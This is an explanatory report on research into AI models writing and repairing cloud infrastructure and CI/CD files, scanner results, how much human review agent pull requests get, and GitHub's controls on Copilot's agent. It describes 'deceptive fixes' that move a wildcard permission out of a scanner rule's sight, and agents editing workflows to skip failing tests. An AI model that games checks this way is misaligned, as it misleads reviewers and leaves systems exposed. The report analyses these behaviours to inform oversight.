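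The team then ran two static scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the valid files. The last two columns below cover only files that models wrote when given the most detailed instructions.

| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
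| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 1 of 14 files | 1 of 14 files |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 0 of 10 files | 0 of 10 files |

WizardCoder wrote valid Terraform almost as often as Gemini did, but only one of its 121 files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. A team that accepted any file Terraform could read would have missed these failures.

Claude's two results are compatible because both are shares of files, not of individual checks, and the scanners had different criteria for passing. A file passed Trivy if it had no finding rated medium, high or critical. It passed Checkov only if it broke none of the scanner's AWS rules, however minor. Of Claude's 134 valid files, 31 passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy and 10 failed both.

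Across all the models, files most often broke the Checkov rules that require a storage bucket to send event notifications (583 times), a bucket to copy its data to another region (534 times) and a private network to log its traffic (229 times). Breaking the first two rules doesn't open a bucket to strangers. Traffic logs help people investigate an attack but don't block access. Trivy also has minor rules, such as the one about a private network's default firewall settings described in Aqua Security's *Default security group should restrict all traffic*. That rule's severity is low, so a file that broke it could still pass in this benchmark.

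Neither 23.1% nor 92.5% measures how many of Claude's files were safe. Vargas and colleagues don't break down Claude's failures by rule, which would have shown how many were serious. Both figures also leave out 36 of the 170 files that Claude wrote from detailed instructions, because those 36 weren't valid. Counting them as failures would lower Claude's Trivy pass rate from 92.5% to 73%. Invalid files were common in the more complex tasks, where security mattered most.

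Security instructions in the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt didn't mention security, four of Claude's files, five of Gemini's and two of GPT-5.4's passed Trivy, and none passed Checkov. Adding a few sentences of general security guidelines raised the Trivy passes to 105, 78 and 51, which accounted for most of Claude's and Gemini's gains. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in web apps, where security instructions made an agent repeat fewer of its mistakes.

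More detail helped Claude and Gemini a little more, but GPT-5.4 dropped to 24 passes. According to Vargas and colleagues, it added encrypted log storage, whose parts referred to each other in ways that Trivy couldn't resolve. Some of its failures may have come from attempts to make the configuration more secure.

The model labeled Claude Opus 4 was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, judging by the name the team used to request it. All seven models are now out of date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer generations since the tests in May 2026, and the four open models were already old by then. Three of those four had appeared in a 2024 benchmark. The exact pass rates are therefore probably a poor guide to current models, but a file can be valid without being secure, whichever model wrote it.

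### A comparison with human-written files

Shaw (2026) argues in *Compared to What?* that such numbers are hard to interpret without human-written files to compare against. The numbers could be high because models are careless, because they write more infrastructure per file, or because the scanners report many problems in almost any file.

Shaw ran three scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, on 1,196 files that models had written for 100 tasks and on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories. Shaw then divided each file's findings by the number of resources the file declared, such as servers, buckets and access roles. Human-written files that declared one resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, while those that declared twenty or more averaged 1.10. Shaw therefore compared model-written files with human-written files of similar size.

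Files from all twelve model setups had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The setups ranged from small open models to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

Scanner strictness probably doesn't explain this gap, because the scanners applied the same standard to the human files. Models typically wrote 13 to 36 resources per file, compared with about five in the human files, but counting findings per resource adjusts for that difference. The data therefore best fit the explanation that models leave out more protections per resource, though the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

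One reason is that 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins. A model that followed those instructions got a finding for it. The first version of Shaw's paper described the tasks as neutral, and Chauhan found the error by checking the published data. Without those 52 tasks, every setup still had at least 2.4 times as many findings per resource as the human files. Only 15 tasks asked for neither secure nor insecure settings, and they are the best test of what a model does by default. The ratio for these tasks was 4.0 by Shaw's classification and 2.5 by Chauhan's, which counted only ten such tasks. Shaw concludes that the benchmark can't measure default behavior.

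The overall ratio also depends heavily on the smallest files. Model-written files had 4.9 times as many findings per resource when they contained one resource, but 1.8 to 2.4 times as many when they contained two to twenty. In larger files the ratio was 1.4, which could be due to chance.

A counting error probably inflates the figure for small files. Shaw's software found an average of 0.90 resources in the models' templates for CloudFormation, AWS's own format. A working CloudFormation template needs at least one resource, so the software must have missed some or counted broken files. Undercounting resources makes a file look smaller than it is and its findings per resource look higher. Shaw acknowledges the undercount, warns against comparing formats and leaves more accurate counting to future work. For now, the middle size groups are probably more reliable, and they suggest about twice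 as many findings as in human files.

The people who wrote the reference templates also worked on different tasks from the models. Many of their files are examples rather than configurations for production systems, and Shaw doesn't know whether this makes the human baseline look better or worse. Having engineers and models complete the same neutral tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty.

The gap was largest in small files, and Shaw points out that these tend to get the least review. The counting error makes the size of the gap doubtful, but Shaw's warning fits the title check at Nx.

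### Repairs that silence a warning

When a scanner flags a file, a developer can ask a model to repair it. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested whether such repairs remove the danger or just the warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models now, each repaired the same 96 faults in Terraform modules, which are reusable sets of files. Of these faults, 68 came from real public projects, and the team planted the other 28 in modules built for the test. The prompt gave the scanner's finding and asked for a minimal fix, but didn't explain what the scanner's rule was meant to prevent.

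In one example, an access policy let its holder take every action of one AWS service on every resource (written as an asterisk). The model split the policy into two statements and moved the asterisk to where the scanner's rule didn't check for it. The table shows this repair's result on each of the five checks, along with the pass rates for all 96 of Gemini's repairs.

| Check | The example repair | Share of repairs that passed |
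|---|---|---|
| Checkov no longer reports the original finding | Passed | 83.3% |
| A full Checkov scan finds nothing at all | Disputed (see below) | 10.4% |
| Terraform's `validate` accepts the file | Passed | 90.6% |
| Terraform can produce a plan | Passed | 39.6% |
| The plan can be compared with the original's | Passed, with the asterisk still there | 38.5% |

Passing the last check means only that a comparison was possible. Reviewers then had to read the plan, and found that the policy gave as much access as before. Alsaid and colleagues call this a deceptive fix. They use the term to describe the result, not the model's intent. They had no record of the models' reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether any model had recognized the gap in the rule.

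The paper reports that the deceptive fixes passed all five checks, but also that nine of Gemini's ten introduced a new Checkov finding, which means they can't pass the full scan. That scan may therefore have flagged most of them, though for a different reason.

A repair can fail the second check and pass the third, so the checks aren't a series of filters. The 10.4% figure is also harsh, because the prompt told the models to fix one finding and leave unrelated resources alone. A model that did this would still fail the full scan if the file had other faults. Many of the real modules couldn't produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked components they needed. The low figures for the last two checks therefore partly reflect the test setup.

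Reviewers judged the 37 Gemini repairs that reached the last check. All 23 in the constructed modules were genuine fixes. Of the 14 in real modules, ten were deceptive, three were genuine and one left the original finding in place. Nine of GPT-4o's 14 repairs in real modules were deceptive, as were eight of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Neither model produced a deceptive fix in the constructed modules. Models that repair planted faults correctly may therefore do less well in real projects, where access rules can be spread over several blocks.

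But the difference shrinks when the rest of the data is included. The team added extra setup so that more of the real modules could produce a plan, which allowed them to judge 31 more Gemini repairs. None was deceptive, 28 were real fixes and three had failed. The totals suggest that these repairs were in additional modules. If so, ten of 45 repairs in real modules were deceptive, or 22% instead of the 71% that the paper emphasizes.

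Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes also involve a single rule, which the paper may have misidentified. Alsaid and colleagues describe CKV2_AWS_11 as a rule against asterisks in access policies, but Vargas and colleagues list it as the rule that requires traffic logs. Checkov's own list has rules against policies that allow every action, but under other numbers. If the findings were really about missing traffic logs, rewriting an access policy couldn't have cleared them, and the nine cases would need another explanation. TerraProbe therefore can't show how often models produce deceptive fixes, though it's plausible that they sometimes do.

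### Repairs with a second and third try

Chauhan tested somewhat newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 50 faulty Terraform files and 20 files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A repair counted as verified if Checkov could read the file, no longer reported the original problem and reported no new ones.

When Chauhan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to fix the server file at the start of this section, it turned off the servers' public address but left the disks unencrypted. A reviewer could easily have accepted this change because it does make the servers safer, but it didn't fix the reported problem. Checkov still reported the missing encryption, and Sonnet added it on the second try.

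Every Terraform repair was readable, but only 32% to 50% of single attempts passed all three tests, depending on the model and the prompt. With Checkov's results as feedback and up to two more tries, the rates rose to 68% for Sonnet, 70% for Maverick and 92% for Opus. Opus fixed 17 files on the first try, 28 on the second and only one on the third. Results improved most for faults that exposed something to the public, where the models' combined rate rose from 17% to 94%.

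The rates for single attempts are low partly because the plainest prompt asked for a security fix without naming the fault, so a model could fail by repairing a different problem. But naming the rule made the Terraform results worse. Chauhan suggests that models then concentrated on the named resource and missed others in the file with the same fault. On Kubernetes, both Claude models fixed every file on the first try with either prompt.

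These results support TerraProbe's point that a readable file may not contain the right fix. They can't show how many of the verified repairs were deceptive, because Checkov both gave the feedback and judged the result. A repair that moved an asterisk to a place Checkov doesn't check would have passed. The 92% for Opus therefore measures how well it could satisfy Checkov, and is probably an upper limit on how often it made the files safer in the intended way.

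### From scanner findings to real risk

Scanners count many things that are unlikely to lead to a break-in. Checkov flags databases that anyone on the internet can reach, but it also flags firewall rules without a description and small cloud programs without performance tracing. According to Shaw, Checkov doesn't rate severity without a paid subscription. The other two scanners do, and they rated about half of their findings in Shaw's model-written files as low or informational and fewer than a fifth as high or critical. Shaw also added the three scanners' findings together, so one fault could count up to three times.

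Some scanner findings are wrong. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 270 configuration scripts that another scanner, GLITCH, had flagged. After they removed the false alarms, only 148 scripts still contained a weakness. GLITCH uses simple templates, and Li and colleagues mention that it can mistake a long row of zeros for an address open to the whole internet. This rate can't be applied to Checkov or Trivy, but it shows how much a raw count may shrink once somebody reads the files.

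A finding can also be correct about a file but wrong about the system. AWS lets a customer turn on encryption for all new disks in an account. The server file above would then create encrypted disks, but a scanner that reads only the file would still report a fault.

However, a scan with no findings shows only that a file broke none of the scanner's rules. Scanners miss problems that depend on what the system is for, as with Moltbook's access rules. A bucket of images for a public website and a bucket of company invoices can have identical settings, so a scanner can't tell them apart by those settings. After the Nx attack, intruders took over a company's AWS account using a role that could create other roles. A scanner could flag that permission, but some deployment systems need it, and the scanner couldn't tell whether this company did.

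Human judgment doesn't easily solve the problem. Shaw asked three cloud security practitioners to rate a sample of the tasks, and they agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a task involved a meaningful security decision. They might have agreed more if they had rated finished files instead of tasks.

None of these experiments created the cloud systems described in the files or tried to break into them. The experiments are good evidence that models leave out recommended settings, and fairly good evidence that instructions and feedback help. They are poor evidence of how many files would let a stranger in. Findings can include missing descriptions and backups, so twice as many findings may not mean twice as many ways in.

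### What single attempts leave out

Vargas and colleagues' main results and all of Shaw's come from models that answered once, without running anything. A coding agent can read the project's existing files, look up current documentation, run Terraform and a scanner, and correct its work, which should prevent many of the failures. In Vargas and colleagues' tests, for example, 346 of the 413 valid files that couldn't produce a plan had a variable without a value. An agent that ran `plan` would have seen the error.

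One round of feedback changed some results a lot. When Vargas and colleagues gave the models the scanner reports on their files and asked for new versions, the share of GPT-5.4's valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. Claude's Checkov pass rate rose from 8.5% to 20.8%. These figures cover all three levels of instruction, so they start lower than those in the table. The before and after groups aren't quite the same, because the models didn't revise files that had already passed both scanners.

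Repeated repair can break security checks that the code already passed. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) reports on 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote Terraform and then repaired it in up to five rounds. The Checkov pass rate rose from 73% to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. In 13.8% of the runs, at least one check that passed in one version failed in the next. Most of these regressions happened when the model restructured the file, much as the Snowflake workflow lost its safe handling of titles during a rewrite. About a third of the checks that regressed passed again in a later round.

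Agyekum and Santos prefer a stricter count, in which 3.3% of runs had a loss. This count includes a rule only if it went from passing everywhere in the file to failing everywhere. They consider most of the other cases measurement errors, because one rule can apply to several resources. But in their own example, two buckets are encrypted at first, and then one fails the encryption check. The strict count leaves this out, although a customer with data in that bucket would probably call it a loss. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

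Feedback from a scanner can also lead a model to make changes that satisfy the scanner without making the file safer. Agyekum and Santos cite work on ordinary code by Chen and colleagues, who found that accepting changes based on a scanner's results could raise the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5% to 20.8%. Agyekum and Santos excluded agents from their study, and Chauhan's retries followed a fixed routine in which the model received a report and rewrote the file. An agent that can also read the scanner's rules might better understand their purpose or find easier ways around them.

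Agents that deploy their own work would get the same feedback as workflow authors, an error when they grant too little access but none when they grant too much. These experiments couldn't measure the effect of that feedback because none of them deployed the files. A scanner might catch an asterisk, but it is less likely to catch a long list of individually reasonable permissions that the program doesn't need.

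## How often agents change infrastructure files, and who reviews them

Several studies from 2026 used GitHub's public records to examine how often agents change infrastructure files in real projects and whether anyone reviews the changes. In the summer of 2025, nearly one in ten of the agents' merged pull requests changed an infrastructure file. Of those that also changed application code, roughly half had no recorded comment or review from another person. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment or review, and later data suggest that review has become more common.

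### How often agents change these files

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) studied part of AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by AI agents. That part has about 33,600 pull requests from five agents, all in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars.

Agents made 711,923 file changes, of which 23,161 (3.25%) were to files in YAML, the text format used for workflows and many other kinds of settings. Of those YAML changes, 7,817 were to CI/CD files, or 1.1% of all changes, and nearly all of these were to GitHub Actions workflows. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 3.25% as the share for CI/CD files.

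The share is much larger by pull request. Agents changed a CI/CD file in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests, or 7.1%. This figure is more useful for planning reviews, because a maintainer accepts or rejects a whole pull request, and a file that could change what runs automatically may be among many ordinary ones.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) counted a wider range of files, including Terraform, container settings and deployment scripts. The study used 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from a newer version of AIDev and a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M, which also includes pull requests by people. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each dataset changed both infrastructure files and application code. Another 4.4% in AIDev and 5.3% in MOSAIC changed infrastructure but not application code. Of the pull requests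 that changed both, over 70% changed a CI/CD file and 10% or fewer changed files that create cloud systems.

Agents now change cloud infrastructure files far more often than they did in early 2025. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests that changed Terraform or similar files between January 2025 and May 2026 for *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* In this dataset, agents' pull requests rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

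Most of these pull requests came from a developer's account or an ordinary bot's, and only a label in the commits showed that an agent had taken part. These outnumbered the openly agent-made ones by 2.6 to 1. A single labeled commit puts the whole pull request in the agent group, which is the same weakness as the co-author line at Snowflake. The count also misses agents that leave no label, so Barrak and colleagues think their figure is a minimum.

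The agents' pull requests were also about four times as long, with a median of 302 changed lines for those from other accounts and 247 for the openly agent-made ones, compared with 71 for people's. Among the pull requests from other accounts, 14.2% broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of the human ones. An AI model assigned these labels, and after checking a sample by hand, Barrak and colleagues don't consider the difference established. But even if agents broaden permissions no more often than people do, reviewers have to check more lines in each pull request to find such a change.

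### What merges and successful builds measure

In Ghaleb's data, maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI/CD files and 71.80% of the others. The mix of agents, rather than stricter treatment, may explain this small gap. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of all the pull requests and had the highest merge rates, but the averages suggest it wrote a smaller share of those with CI/CD changes. Maintainers merged Copilot's and Devin's pull requests more often when they included such changes. For Copilot, the rates were 58.67% with a CI/CD change and 40.92% without.

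Ghaleb also compared the results of 99,930 workflow runs. They succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub Actions file and 74.87% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code, and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny.

The first conclusion is fair if "reliable" means that the build works. The suggestion about scrutiny doesn't follow, at least for security, because a job with far more access than it needs will usually still succeed.

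Some workflows also can't run before they are merged. Neither the unsafe version of Snowflake's workflow nor Nx's title check could have run on the pull request that introduced it, so any passing checks on those pull requests came from other workflows.

### Mixed changes and their matched pairs

Soualhi and Suleiman studied whether adding infrastructure files to a change slows it down or attracts more review. Pull requests that mix infrastructure and application code tend to be larger, which would make a plain comparison misleading, so the researchers paired each one with a pull request that changed only application code. Both had to come from the same agent, use the same family of programming languages, affect the same general part of a project, such as its web pages, and change a similar number of application files. Either both changed tests or neither did.

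Matching produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC. About 30% of the mixed pull requests in AIDev and 34% in MOSAIC had no good match, mainly because they were too large, so the results apply to changes of ordinary size.

The paper calls this a causal study, but the two members of a pair could come from different projects. Careful maintainers might both review more and ask agents for more infrastructure work. The method adjusts for a project's popularity in some calculations but can't adjust for its maintainers' habits.

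In AIDev, the median mixed pull request took 16.60 hours to merge and the median application-only one took 3.47 hours, which gives the 13.13-hour delay in the paper's abstract. The abstract describes this as a delay for changes that people reviewed, but the calculation includes all 687 pairs, reviewed or not. The median difference within pairs was only 0.84 hours. In MOSAIC, mixed changes merged slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

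These overall medians are hard to interpret because they combine two very different groups. Mixed changes that no other person commented on or reviewed merged in a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC. When another person did comment or review, the medians were 49.80 hours in AIDev and 15.59 hours in MOSAIC. Few changes took close to the overall median time, and a small shift in the proportion of changes in each group can move that median by hours.

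The table shows how many pull requests merged without any recorded comment or review from a person other than the author.

| Author and dataset | Pairs | Application code only | Mixed with infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The abstract combines the agents' results for mixed changes into one range, 43.1% to 56.2%, but the datasets show opposite patterns. In AIDev, agents' pull requests were formally reviewed more often when they included infrastructure files (53.1%, compared with 47.5% without them). In MOSAIC, they were reviewed less often (36.2%, compared with 52.5%). The MOSAIC result rests on few cases (45 of 80 mixed changes merged without outside comment, compared with 34 of the 80 changes they were matched with) and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical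 significance. Infrastructure files made almost no difference to the review of people's pull requests.

Soualhi and Suleiman read this as a sign that oversight of agents is volatile. A simpler explanation is that the datasets contain different mixes of agents. AIDev was missing the file lists for 94.5% of the Claude Code pull requests from those two months, 5,004 in all, so the study left them out. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute the missing lists to limits on how much data GitHub returns for very large changes. As a result, Claude Code accounts for only 52 of the 979 mixed changes from AIDev, but 55 of the 117 from MOSAIC. Copilot accounts for 42% of them in AIDev and 20% in MOSAIC.

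People supervise these agents in different ways. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 364 merged pull requests that researchers read by hand. A person had visibly asked for changes or added commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so a request from the developer who gave it the task counts as outside feedback. A developer who runs an agent on their own machine may correct it there, and GitHub has no record of those corrections.

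### Turning odds into probabilities

The abstract also reports that being an agent reduces "the odds of human review by 63.7%." This figure comes from 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC whose authors had no formal role in the project. It covers changes of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how people review infrastructure changes specifically. In this group, 82.7% of human-written pull requests and 63.6% of agent-written ones had a review from someone else.

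It would be easy to read 63.7% as the share of reviews that disappear. But odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and they change faster than probabilities when an event is common. As an illustration, take the human review rate as the starting point:

- A probability of 82.7% means odds of 0.827 ÷ 0.173, or about 4.78 to 1.
- Reducing those odds by 63.7% leaves 4.78 × 0.363, or about 1.74 to 1.
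- Odds of 1.74 to 1 mean a probability of 1.74 ÷ 2.74, or about 63%.

The share of pull requests that get a review therefore falls from 83% for people to 63% for agents, a drop of a little under a quarter, and the share without one roughly doubles, from 17% to 37%. If people's pull requests were reviewed only half the time, the same reduction in odds would lower the rate from 50% to 27%. The calculation is only an illustration because the 63.7% reduction in odds comes from a model that adjusts for size, tests and the project's popularity, while the 82.7% review rate for people is a raw figure. Still, the calculated 63% is very close to the agents' actual rate.

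Ghaleb's paper has a smaller version of the same problem. It says pull requests without CI/CD changes are 1.21 times more likely to merge, but 1.21 is the odds ratio. The ratio of the merge rates is 1.06.

These records show a gap in review, but it may not mean that maintainers accept strangers' AI-written code without checking it. Contributors without write access can't merge their own work, so a maintainer or an automatic rule must have accepted each of these changes. An agent's account may also have no formal role in a project even when a maintainer assigned it the task. If the study counted such accounts as outsiders, it compared some work that maintainers had requested with unsolicited work.

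### Changes that alter their own checks

Soualhi and Suleiman describe a "circular verification failure", in which a pull request changes the checks meant to test it. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, GitHub runs the pull request's own copy of the workflow. Suppose an agent adds a feature that breaks three tests and, in the same pull request, edits the workflow to skip them. GitHub then shows a green check mark, and a maintainer who relies on it would think the feature had passed.

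An agent may edit a workflow to skip tests without intending to deceive anyone. The tests might be out of date, or the agent might be following reasonable instructions to get the build passing. Somebody has to read the change to know whether skipping the tests was justified, so merging without review is riskier here than for an ordinary change. If an edit removes a security scan, later pull requests lose it too.

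The study doesn't show how often changes escaped their own checks, and its range of 43.1% to 56.2% can't be taken as that share. The study classified files by name and location and didn't examine what the edits did, so some of the workflow changes may have added checks. More than a fifth of the mixed pull requests didn't touch a CI/CD file. Adding a new workflow also leaves the existing ones in place, and their results are as reliable as before.

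Soualhi and Suleiman connect the problem to a known attack in which an outsider rewrites a workflow to run their own code. GitHub's limits on jobs from forks reduce that danger before a merge, but after a merge the file belongs to the project and can run with whatever access it requests. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects require someone other than the author to approve any change to workflow or cloud folders, and that they turn off automatic merging there. This would have prevented the unreviewed merges, though Nx already required an owner's approval and still merged its title check.

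### What the review records leave out

These studies record no review when a maintainer reads every line of a change, finds nothing wrong and merges it without commenting. They also can't include a conversation in a chat program or a developer's reading of the agent's work before opening the pull request. But they count a quick approval as a review even if the approver read nothing.

Soualhi and Suleiman studied only merged changes, which makes review look less effective than it was. Their data excludes any pull request that a maintainer closed after finding an agent's workflow dangerous.

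*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) included unmerged pull requests and still found little visible review. Of the agents' pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing 15.9%. The paper used the same part of AIDev as Ghaleb, so it isn't independent evidence about other projects.

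However, when Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Much of the low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests therefore seems to come from the kinds of projects that use agents heavily, rather than from different treatment within a project. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human work.

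Reviews by agents provide less protection than their number suggests, because attackers in the live tests by Isbarov and colleagues could mislead a reviewing agent into missing a planted flaw. The workflows that run these reviewers are also infrastructure files that need checking. *GHAgentCI* (2026) examined 9,265 workflows that run coding agents and found that review was the most common task, at 38.4%. Of the workflows that start from issues or comments, 85% restrict who can start them, but only 19% state the token's permissions. The rest depend on the repository's default permissions.

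The age of the data matters more than most of these problems. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agents from mid-2025, and both the agents and people's habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for pull requests from humans, which was about 14%.

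This is fairly good evidence that the mid-2025 figures make review look worse than it is today. But it isn't specific to infrastructure files, and it doesn't mean that a second person now reads most of the agents' work. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

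Agents' pull requests get independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less often if not. For infrastructure files, it seems safer not to count the developer. The developer who asked Nx's agent for a title check, for example, would have judged it mainly by whether it checked titles. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. More pull requests could therefore get a review, but a less thorough one.

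### Changes labeled as security work

Maintainers look harder at some of what agents write. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of the same AIDev pull requests for security terms, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 1,293 as security work, or 3.85% of all the pull requests. These included fixes for known flaws, new login features and changes to access settings.

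Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests and 77.3% of the other closed ones. The security pull requests took a median of 3.92 hours to close, compared with 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. They also received more than twice as many comments and formal reviews and, on average, changed about twice as many files.

Size explains most of the difference in merge rates. When Siddiq and colleagues compared pull requests with descriptions of similar length, the gap disappeared for short and medium ones. Among those with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security changes and 60.2% of the others. The long security changes took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 for the others. Maintainers merged 79.2% of people's security pull requests in the same projects, but that comparison doesn't adjust for size.

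The extra attention went mostly to new security features, which took a median of about ten hours to close. Changes to security settings and policies closed in a median of 52 minutes, the fastest of the four categories, and had the highest merge rate at 70%. Some settings changes may be easy to check, but many of the earlier cases depended on a small settings change or omission, such as a missing permissions line or a database table left open.

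This study included a change only if its title or description used a security term. The Nx pull request was for checking titles and Snowflake's was called "Update jira workflows", so neither would have qualified unless its description mentioned security. Reviewers may also overlook changes that aren't described in security terms. A list of files that always need a security review would cover these changes, however the author or agent described them.

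## GitHub's rules for agents that edit workflows and approve changes

GitHub can limit the damage from a change that nobody read closely by restricting what the change's workflows can access, or by stopping them from running until a person approves. It restricted access for Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, and required approval for Copilot's coding agent. GitHub has since made that approval optional and built a stricter system for running agents in workflows. In September 2026 it also began letting Copilot approve pull requests.

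### Restricted access or a person's approval

Dependabot opens pull requests that move a project to newer versions of the packages it uses. A new version is outside code that somebody may have tampered with, so GitHub gives the workflows on these pull requests little access. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that these workflows get a read-only token, which can't approve pull requests, and a separate set of secrets. When Dependabot works out which versions to install, it runs in an isolated environment that can't reach the repository's secrets.

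GitHub launched Copilot's coding agent as a preview on May 19, 2025. A maintainer assigns it an issue, and it writes the code, pushes it to a new branch and opens a pull request. The branch is in the project's own repository, not in a fork, so its workflows can have a write token and the repository's secrets. The agent can also edit the workflow files. As a protection, GitHub held every workflow run that Copilot triggered until someone with write access approved it.

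GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes the approval requirement as treating Copilot like an outside contributor. The comparison is only partly accurate. GitHub's limits on jobs from forks normally still apply to an outsider's workflows after a maintainer approves them, but Copilot's workflows could have much more access, and the approval was the only protection. A malicious package in a Dependabot run could steal fairly little, while one careless approval of a Copilot run could expose the repository's main credentials.

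Dependabot's design has drawbacks. Tests that need a secret presumably fail unless somebody adds that secret to the separate set. The restrictions also end when a maintainer merges the update, because the new package then runs wherever the project uses it.

### Khan's finding and the fixes

Khan found that the approval covered runs that Copilot started, but not runs that other people started from a workflow Copilot had written. Khan reported this two days after the launch, and François Proulx of Boost Security found it independently a few days later. GitHub's first fix, on May 22 or 23 (Khan gives both dates), stopped pull requests aimed at a Copilot branch from starting `pull_request_target` workflows. GitHub fixed a related timing flaw in July. A second report was still open when Khan retested it on December 2, 2025, and Khan withheld the details.

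GitHub also limited who can instruct the agent. Since August 2025, according to *Copilot coding agent* (GitHub, 2025), Copilot acts on a comment on its pull requests only if the comment mentions it by name and comes from someone with write access. GitHub described the change as a response to user feedback, but it also keeps people without write access from steering the agent through comments. One of them may still have written the original issue, so the maintainer has to read it carefully before assigning it to Copilot.

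GitHub made a broader fix on December 8, 2025, when it began taking `pull_request_target` workflows only from the default branch. It made the change, which it had announced on November 7, because attackers had exploited leftover workflows on other branches, as happened at Nx. Outsiders now can't trigger such a workflow on an agent's branch until somebody merges it into the default branch.

In the same announcement, GitHub changed the rules for protected environments, which Nx adopted to guard its npm token. GitHub used to compare an environment's branch rules with the pull request's branch, whose name an outsider can choose. It now compares them with the version of the code that the workflow runs on.

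GitHub moved the date for blocking the trigger by default in public repositories from November 2 to December 2, 2026. It scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each in November so that projects could see what would break. Administrators can still allow the trigger for the whole repository or for particular workflow files.

This permission is in a policy, outside the workflow file, but a project can turn off the June 2026 protection in the checkout action by adding a line to the workflow. GitHub named that option `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that reviewers and scanners would notice it. An agent that keeps editing a file until the job passes could still add the line, just as it could add the asterisk in Anthropic's example. The policy protects better against a careless agent, because the agent couldn't change it unless its credentials included administrative rights.

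Neither rule would have changed anything at Snowflake or Cline, because their workflows started from issues. GitHub has also stopped `pull_request_target` workflows from writing to the default branch's cache, although a workflow can opt out. In its guide to the trigger, GitHub doesn't extend this limit to workflows that start from issues, such as Cline's.

### Waiving the approval

Copilot's workflow runs require a person's approval by default, but since March 13, 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement with one setting. GitHub argues that waiting for approval delays feedback on Copilot's work, including test results, and that some teams will accept the risk in order to work faster.

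GitHub warns in its documentation for the agent's settings that unreviewed code from Copilot could gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. It tells people who keep the approval to check changes to the workflow folder especially carefully. A team that gives Copilot dozens of tasks a day gains the most from waiving the approval, but it then also runs the most unreviewed code with the project's credentials.

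According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), Copilot runs the project's tests, CodeQL, a search for exposed secrets and a Copilot code review before asking for a review, then tries to fix any problems they find. These checks are free and on by default, but administrators can turn them off, for example when CodeQL takes too long. A repository with both the approval and the checks turned off would run Copilot's code with very few safeguards.

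By default, everyone with write access can start workflows, but since June 2026 an organization's administrators have been able to give accounts write access without letting them start workflows. GitHub lists Copilot, Dependabot and GitHub Apps among the accounts these rules can cover. This partly answers Khan's complaint that GitHub had given its own agent a protection that other companies' agents couldn't use. Khan wanted the developers of those agents to be able to request the protection, but the new rules leave the decision to each customer.

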